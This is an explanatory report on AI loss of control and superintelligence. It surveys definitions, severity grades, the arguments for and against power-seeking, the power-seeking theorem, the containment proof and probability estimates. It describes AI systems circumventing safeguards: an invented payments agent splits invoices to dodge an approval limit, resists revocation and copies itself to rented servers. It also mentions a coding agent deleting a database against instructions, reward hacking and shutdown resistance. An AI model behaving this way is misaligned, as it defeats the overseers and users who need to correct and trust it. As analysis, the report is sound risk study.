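# Loss of control and superintelligence as risks for organisations: the arguments, the evidence and how to decide without an agreed probability

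## What loss of control and superintelligence mean

Generative AI is the family of models that companies train on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Public debate often treats superintelligence, which is a level of ability, as the same thing as loss of control, which is a relation between AI systems and the people meant to direct them. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think that generative AI could become superintelligent and lead to loss of control. Others find this implausible, or think that the concern distracts from near-term harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause or could cause as people now use them, such as fraud,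 discrimination, data leaks and errors.

The worry is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, traces it to three founders of computing: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people in every intellectual activity, and said it would be the last invention people need ever make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name "superintelligence" (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025). A closely related idea is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

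### How a model becomes an agent

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others, based on human ratings or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks. Nobody writes the rules that determine the finished model's answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

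At this point the model still only turns a prompt into an output. To make an AI agent, a developer or customer adds software, known as scaffolding, that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer on which it can run programs. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model produces a plan and a first action, such as a request to open a file. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then produces the next action, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

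A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete a file or send a payment by mistake, leaving people less time to step in. Agents also now work through long sequences of steps. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among recent AI feats the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

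### Superintelligence, competence and power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither document specifies whether the AI must outperform people individually or people working together.

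Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and experts who could first build a superintelligence could match any system.

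Researchers usually call general competence below the level of superintelligence artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Genewein and colleagues use that term for a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Both AGI and superintelligence require competence across a wide range of tasks. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else, so it is neither. Actual systems are better at some tasks than others, and on their account the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things.

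*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, does not keep the two levels apart. It defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban could therefore cover an AI as good as an ordinary office worker at most things, which Genewein and colleagues would place well short of superintelligence. The definition at the start of this section sits between the two. Anyone who compares forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive has to check which definition each forecaster used.

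The bill's second test covers any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. This is a test of power, which is different from competence. A brilliant system can affect very little from a sealed computer, and a mediocre one can do real damage if it has the password to a company's bank account. Genewein and colleagues argue that even a system far above the human level would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the mathematics of computation would still limit it, and that nobody can assume it could cure ageing or restore the climate. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether great competence would lead to power anyway, for example through persuasion or breaking into other computers.

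### Loss of control and its three conditions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which nobody any longer controls one or several general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They require three conditions to hold together, but their definition does not mention superintelligence.

The system must have *sufficient capability* to undermine human control. Experts disagree on the exact combination of capabilities required, but they usually include deception, carrying out long plans, evading monitoring, persuading people, copying itself to other machines, and situational awareness, which is the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues define all of these by what a system does, without assuming anything about consciousness, so "deception"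 means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

The system must also have a *propensity* to use those capabilities harmfully. Somebody might instruct it to, but the more common concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to act on goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment can come from a badly chosen training target. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

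People must also put the system in an *environment that allows the harm*. The most important features of the environment are how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a customer-service desk), what the AI can reach (such as the internet or rented computing power), and what it has permission to do. If any of the three conditions is missing, the scenario does not happen. For example, a misaligned system is only a nuisance if it cannot evade a simple monitor or cannot reach anything important.

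The discussion so far concerns active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a passive kind, which this report calls gradual loss of control. In gradual loss of control, people and institutions lose the ability to steer events because they hand over more and more decisions to AI, without any system undermining them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the literature seldom explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. Under this definition, an organisation can lose control to AI that is far below superintelligence, and the AI need not gain any control itself. For example, a court loses some control when AI-generated fake evidence swamps it. The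 definition is useful for managers, but it is too broad to define the severe risk because it includes losses that the paper says have existed for a long time, and nobody disputes that these occur.

### Three grades of the same failure

A vocabulary for the range between a mishap and a catastrophe comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met some published definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave them three grades:

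- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

An invented case shows how one fault could fall under each. A wholesaler lets an agent pay its suppliers, with instructions to clear every invoice within a day and to pass anything above $5,000 to a manager. The manager is slow, so the agent starts splitting large invoices into parts of less than $5,000 and paying them without approval. On Thursday the manager notices, revokes the agent's password and recovers all but $40,000, so the fault is a deviation.

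Now suppose that thousands of firms and several banks run the same product with the same fault. The agents treat a lost password as another obstacle to clearing invoices, so by the time the firms and banks start revoking passwords, the agents have already opened new accounts and started copies of themselves on rented servers. Banks suspend business payments for ten days while engineers rebuild the systems, and the economy loses $50 billion. The loss is limited because people regain control.

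The strict grade would require far more capable successors that run power stations and food distribution as well as payments, defeat every attempt to remove them, and keep diverting what people need to live until nobody is left. The fault is still that a system works around a safeguard between it and its target. But this case is very far from the second one, and the invoice trick doesn't show how a system would get from one to the other. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be many ways to reach extinction.

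Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, although it is the only grade with real examples. In one, a coding system deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and on a literal reading the deleted database would qualify. Stix and colleagues reject that reading because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the European market, and because all 12 of their scenarios are far larger. They class eight of those scenarios as bounded and four as strict. In the wording used by Bengio and colleagues, "extremely costly" corresponds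 roughly to bounded and "impossible" to strict.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a US government assessment of threats to the nation and adjusted for inflation. The line is based on harm to a country, so a $200 million loss would count as a deviation even if it bankrupted a firm. The two axes are also less independent than they look, because the same dollar estimate is used for both severity and persistence. The grades are best treated as rough names for regions, which is all that Stix and colleagues claim for them.

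### Hypothetical risks and unknown odds

A risk is hypothetical if the harm has never occurred in full and people infer it from argument and partial evidence. Bounded and strict loss of control are hypothetical in this sense, whereas fraud with AI-generated voices has already occurred. Bengio and colleagues draw much the same distinction between AI risks that now have robust empirical evidence behind them and those for which the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Hypothetical risks, which also include full-scale nuclear war, can be likely or unlikely.

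Warehouse fires are a risk with known odds, because an insurer that covers ten thousand warehouses can count the fires each year, and a competitor with the same records will reach a similar figure. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them.

The growth of AI illustrates both halves of that definition. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. If the yearly rate were 5, the factor would be about 10 million, a thousand times less. Better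 measurements could narrow this disagreement because it is about a number. But Genewein and colleagues also say nobody can yet tell whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute, or whether each equal step in ability will require multiplying it again. Two forecasters who disagree about that are using different models, so they can accept the same data and still make very different forecasts.

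Experts also disagree about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to different expectations about AI systems' future capabilities, their propensities and how people will deploy them, so each of the three conditions is disputed separately. Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of risks that usually scores each one for likelihood and for impact. Loss of control is hard to score this way because nobody can supply a likelihood that the others would accept.

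### Who can affect what

Developers, the organisations that train advanced AI models, have the most influence on capability and propensity because they choose the training and tests and decide whether to release the model. Twelve of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A safety framework is a published policy that specifies the safeguards that particular capabilities or findings would require.

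User organisations buy or deploy AI and do not train advanced models. A hospital or a wholesaler can do little about what a model is able or inclined to do, but it decides where to put an agent, what the agent can reach and what it may do without asking. These decisions shape the third condition, the environment. In the invented case, the wholesaler could have had its bank enforce the limit on each supplier's daily total, and the agent's workaround would have failed whatever its propensity. A careful firm protects itself this way but hardly changes the odds of a failure that spreads through thousands of others.

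Regulators can set terms for both. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, and the European code asks developers to assess and mitigate it. Insurers can set prices and conditions, for example by charging a firm more for an agent with wide permissions or refusing to cover it. Bengio and colleagues list insurance among the ways to shift who bears the losses and to encourage investment in safety. Insurers need to estimate a probability to set a premium. Deviations should in time produce the claims record they need to do this, but no such record exists for the bounded and strict grades.

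## The case that AI could surpass people and escape their control

The case for taking loss of control seriously joins several claims that mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have made since the 1960s. Roughly as its holders would put it, it runs:

1. AI can exceed human ability by a wide margin.
2. AI that does AI research may speed up its own progress.
3. High ability does not imply good goals.
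4. Training selects for what the developer rewards, which can differ from what the developer meant.
5. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

The conclusion is that people could build a system that is more capable than they are, has goals they never chose, and has reasons to stop them from correcting it. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards across many situations. Some versions of the argument do without one of the premises. For example, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts little weight on fast self-improvement.

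### Human ability as a limit

Carlsmith sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level, because the brain has physical limits that computers don't share. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A processor can run about ten million times faster than a neuron, a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and engineers can copy or edit a program far more easily than a brain. These advantages don't guarantee that present methods will get past the human level.

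Some critics object that intelligence consists of many different abilities, so "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many respects, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. He is more doubtful about a popular argument on his own side, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI.

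### AI that improves AI

Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, leading to an intelligence explosion. This argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out this assumption and called it the proportionality thesis.

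The argument for an intelligence explosion fails without something like that assumption. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example. If a system's first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the system can keep improving for ever without reaching double its original intelligence.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that the growth assumptions are far too strong. Most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Real quantities can follow such a curve for a while and then leave it. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that world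 population would reach infinity in 2026.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling steadily from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added money and people while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. On the other side, Chalmers notes that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, produced something enormously better, the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very start of computing, before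 anyone had used up the easy ideas.

Defenders of the explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find. They put it into their equations and ask whether the feedback outruns it. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out, economists measure the returns to research as

r = λ / β

where λ measures how much research progress responds to extra research effort (it falls when researchers duplicate one another's work) and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Doubling the accumulated research effort then produces about r doublings in the efficiency of the software. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is 1.2, doubling the research multiplies efficiency by 2.3, so the research workforce more than doubles and growth speeds up. If r is 0.8,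 efficiency rises only 1.7 times, each round falls a little further short, and growth slows down.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds bottlenecks to the same calculation. In that model, research capacity can grow no faster than the slower of two rates: the growth in effective computing power and the decline in the share of research tasks that only humans can do. An intelligence explosion follows if and only if the returns exceed 1 after this adjustment.

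This answers part of Thorstad's objection. His drug figures show that β is large in pharmacology, but discovering a drug does not create more drug researchers, so his example lacks the feedback at issue. His other arguments still count, and the value of r for AI is uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the most detailed study so far, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024, found that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Thorstad is also arguing against growth that continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst of growth that ended much sooner could still make AI more intelligent than its overseers and leave them little time to correct mistakes.

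### Ability and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a system's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its ultimate goal could be. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarises it in *Instrumental Divergence*, nothing about intelligence itself rules out a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is a reason not to assume that a highly intelligent machine would share the goals of a highly intelligent person.

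Carlsmith argues that an AI could understand ethics better than people do and still kill them to make paperclips, because knowing what is right is separate from acting on it. He gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win or fight poverty, even once it had learned what people mean by "good". Atrocities committed by intelligent people support the same view. Carlsmith finds it harder to judge whether very intelligent agents might all find cooperation to be in their interest. But he thinks people would be unwise to rely on this when the AI is much stronger than they are and has little to gain from them.

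The reply defends the orthogonality thesis only as a claim about what is possible in principle. In practice, high intelligence and decent goals could still go together very often, a point Carlsmith credits to Chalmers. Gallow adds that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind could want. The thesis therefore implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that any particular system will have bad ones. Any prediction about that has to be based on how developers make these systems.

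### What training rewards

Reward misspecification is the usual name for the badly chosen training targets mentioned earlier. The developer rewards a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and the system can earn the reward without achieving that aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so it could see no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering.

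Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because more than one goal would earn it during training, as with the coin-collecting agent in the previous section. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that developers will miss some of them, but he objects that the argument depends on very large faults. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that want something else so badly that it outweighs every other consideration. He says the known examples are nowhere near this severe and often involve very simple programs. Language models, by contrast, have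 absorbed a great deal of human moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer shows that a model can recognise the right thing to do when asked. It is weaker evidence of what an agent will do on a long task after training has rewarded something slightly different. Being able to explain why tomatoes need water would not have made the agent with the bucket any safer. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system with seriously bad goals would have a reason to hide them. Still, he is right that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why errors of this kind would grow so large, and two experiments in small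 game worlds are not enough to explain it.

### Reasons to survive and gain resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would share some intermediate aims. Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whether that is calculating digits of pi or curing a disease, if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and has more resources.

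Under this premise, a malfunctioning AI might work against the people trying to fix it, because it would have a bad goal and good reasons to keep pursuing it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

Thorstad finds three claims conflated here. The first and weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second, that most agents will pursue power, doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and weigh them against one another. Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third and strongest claim, that agents will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, certainly doesn't follow. The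 argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but its defenders usually argue for the first.

Gallow tests the idea with decision theory. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to make some choices than others. If nothing favoured any of her n options, she would choose each with probability 1/n. Gallow finds that she is instead more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later.

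In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. If an AI wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk. Even the bias towards having more choices is not clearly a bias towards power. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow explained that two effects oppose each other. More plans begin with a step that preserves options, which makes such a step likelier, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a given decision. He concludes that the biases he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further on one point and argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its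 goals at all.

There are two replies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is close to the situation people fear. The second reply is that nobody will draw an agent's goals at random. Developers want agents that finish long and difficult tasks, and an agent that loses its computers halfway through won't finish them, so fetching milk is a poor model of such work. But this reply relies on knowing what AI systems are actually like, and the argument was originally attractive because it seemed not to need that knowledge.

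### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematics. In a small invented example, an agent can either switch itself off for ever or enter a room with two spots, A and B, and stay for ever at whichever it chooses. The three endings (off, A and B) carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible orders. Switching off is best in the two orders where "off" gets the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. With 999 spots in the room and a thousand different rewards, switching off would be best in only one in a thousand of the possible orders.

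The general version uses a Markov decision process, which is a model with a finite number of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

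POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V\*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent starting from s can collect, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Power in this sense is how well an agent can do from s, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

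They then prove that if the options one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of the options another action leaves open, the first action tends to be optimal. "Tends to" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. The proof also requires that the agent can reach the relevant states only by those two actions. A related result covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Since being off is one state with no way out, such agents tend to avoid it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later showed that more options make the tendency stronger. In one toy environment, at least three quarters of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, and in the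 video game Pac-Man perhaps only one in a million would favour dying at once.

In the theorem, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment, which answers the objection that worries about it merely project human instincts onto machines. But the theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

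Thorstad objects to that gap in the argument. Staying switched on falls far short of taking over the world, and "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. He also objects to the way the argument counts states. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, the designer has an easy fix. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states, which undermines the original argument about shutdown as well.

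Thorstad's last point is that developers do not assign rewards to outcomes at random. He draws a comparison with his own values. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and although he might have preferred any of a great many crimes, he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing did not give him values at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

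The dispute is really about trained systems, for which the theory is less settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the theorem in 2023, arguing formally that an agent which learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also reports that Turner himself has since urged caution, arguing that trained policies do not in general optimise reward. The theorem gives a reason to test AI systems for resistance to shutdown, but it cannot show how likely they are to resist.

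### The containment proof

If a dangerous system might resist correction, one safeguard would be a program that inspects every AI before it runs and blocks any that would harm people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can do this perfectly in every case. The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of working out whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and input.

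The proof starts from the assumption that a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The second program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Because this works for any T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program on any input, so its checker would have to handle all of them.

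The result rules out only a method that works for every possible program. It is still easy to tell that a program that prints one word and then ends will stop. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for some inputs. The difficulty affects any general-purpose programming language in which somebody could write a harmful instruction, not only superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and that phone users are right, for practical purposes, not to worry.

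Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly: the checker must block every harmful program and allow all the others. A checker that blocked everything it couldn't clear would fail this definition because it would reject many harmless programs, but an engineer responsible for a dangerous system might accept that. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that the methods for proving programs safe work only on narrow classes of program, and that an AI narrow enough to verify would be no use against epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what is practical and useful, which the proof does not establish. The proof rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open whether people could contain a particular system on particular computers with particular permissions.

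### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith tries to estimate the risk that such premises imply. He divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
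| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5% |

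Carlsmith's 40% estimate in the fifth row assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and his figure would be much lower without that assumption. Multiplying unconditional guesses would therefore give a meaningless answer. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A chain like this can understate the risk. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. People may also fail to imagine what the world would look like if the earlier steps had come true, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are. And catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, for instance if someone built such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore regards his product as a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he is considering.

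The chain can also overstate the risk. A short chain may hide several doubtful steps inside one premise, as seems to happen in the premise that takes a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of everybody. Carlsmith suspects that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong in ways nobody discussed, and he acknowledges that most of the people he talks to about AI already share his concern. He recast the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. With low and high guesses for each step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement than for measuring the risk, because two people who arrive at 1% and 40% can compare their estimates for each step and see where they differ.

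### The strong version and the acute version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, thinks this outcome is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In a 2023 statement quoted by Gallow, he called it the obvious result that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reasoning Gallow attributes to Yudkowsky relies heavily on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In this argument, human minds are a tiny fraction of the minds that are possible, so a machine mind will probably want something alien to us. It would not need to hate people to destroy them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

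Bostrom uses the same two theses but hedges most of his claims. The strong version cannot be hedged this way, because near-certainty requires that almost any goal an AI might end up with would lead it to seek catastrophic amounts of power and that nothing in training would prevent this. Gallow's results count against drawing such a confident conclusion from rationality alone, but they do not show that superintelligence would be safe. Someone who thinks present training methods are very likely to produce dangerous goals could still reach Yudkowsky's conclusion.

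On 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he now considers the risk of losing control acute. The first of his two claims about current AI development is that AI may soon automate AI research completely. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano's own guess runs from several months to several years. He thinks the resulting feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If it is, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that much progress would produce superintelligence.

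Christiano also claims that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to undermine human control, seek resources and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that merely coincided with reward during training. He says public evidence from recent incidents suggests the danger is no longer only theoretical. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

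Christiano's argument doesn't assume that AI systems are drawn at random from the space of possible minds, so much of what Gallow and Thorstad say about counting desires or reward functions doesn't apply to it. It does assume that r is high enough, and that the faults of today's agents will grow more dangerous with ability instead of being trained away. The statement is short and argues for neither assumption at length. He also thinks that developers can reduce the risk considerably by slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence about their safeguards, which would make little sense if the outcome were as fixed as the strong version implies.

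### Which premises are conceptual and which are empirical

The "in principle" form of orthogonality is a conceptual claim, and examples like the chess program are the right way to argue about it. The claim that power would be useful for most goals is also conceptual, and Gallow thinks it is true by definition on some meanings of "power". The power-seeking theorem and the containment proof are mathematics, and the open question about both is whether real systems fit their assumptions. The claim that AI could exceed human ability is partly conceptual, since it assumes there is nothing special about the limits of the brain. When AI might do so, and by which methods, are empirical questions.

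A forecast that AI will surpass people and escape their control, beyond the claim that it could, depends on three empirical questions: what the returns to AI research are once AI does the work, how far the goals of trained systems depart from what developers meant, and whether capable agents seek power when doing so harms people. Observation could change estimates of all three a good deal. If measured returns fell well below 1, Christiano's timetable would lose most of its support. If capable agents reliably accepted shutdown in the middle of a valuable task, that would be evidence against power-seeking, although a system able to recognise the test might accept shutdown only during testing.

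## The case that AI will stay controllable by ordinary means

The best-known argument against forecasts that people will lose control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology that is normal in their sense can still have enormous effects. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and exclude military AI.

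Other sceptics, most notably the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that today's generative models will not lead to superintelligence. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through society. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example. The language model is the method, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages take longer because they depend on testing, habits, workplaces and law.

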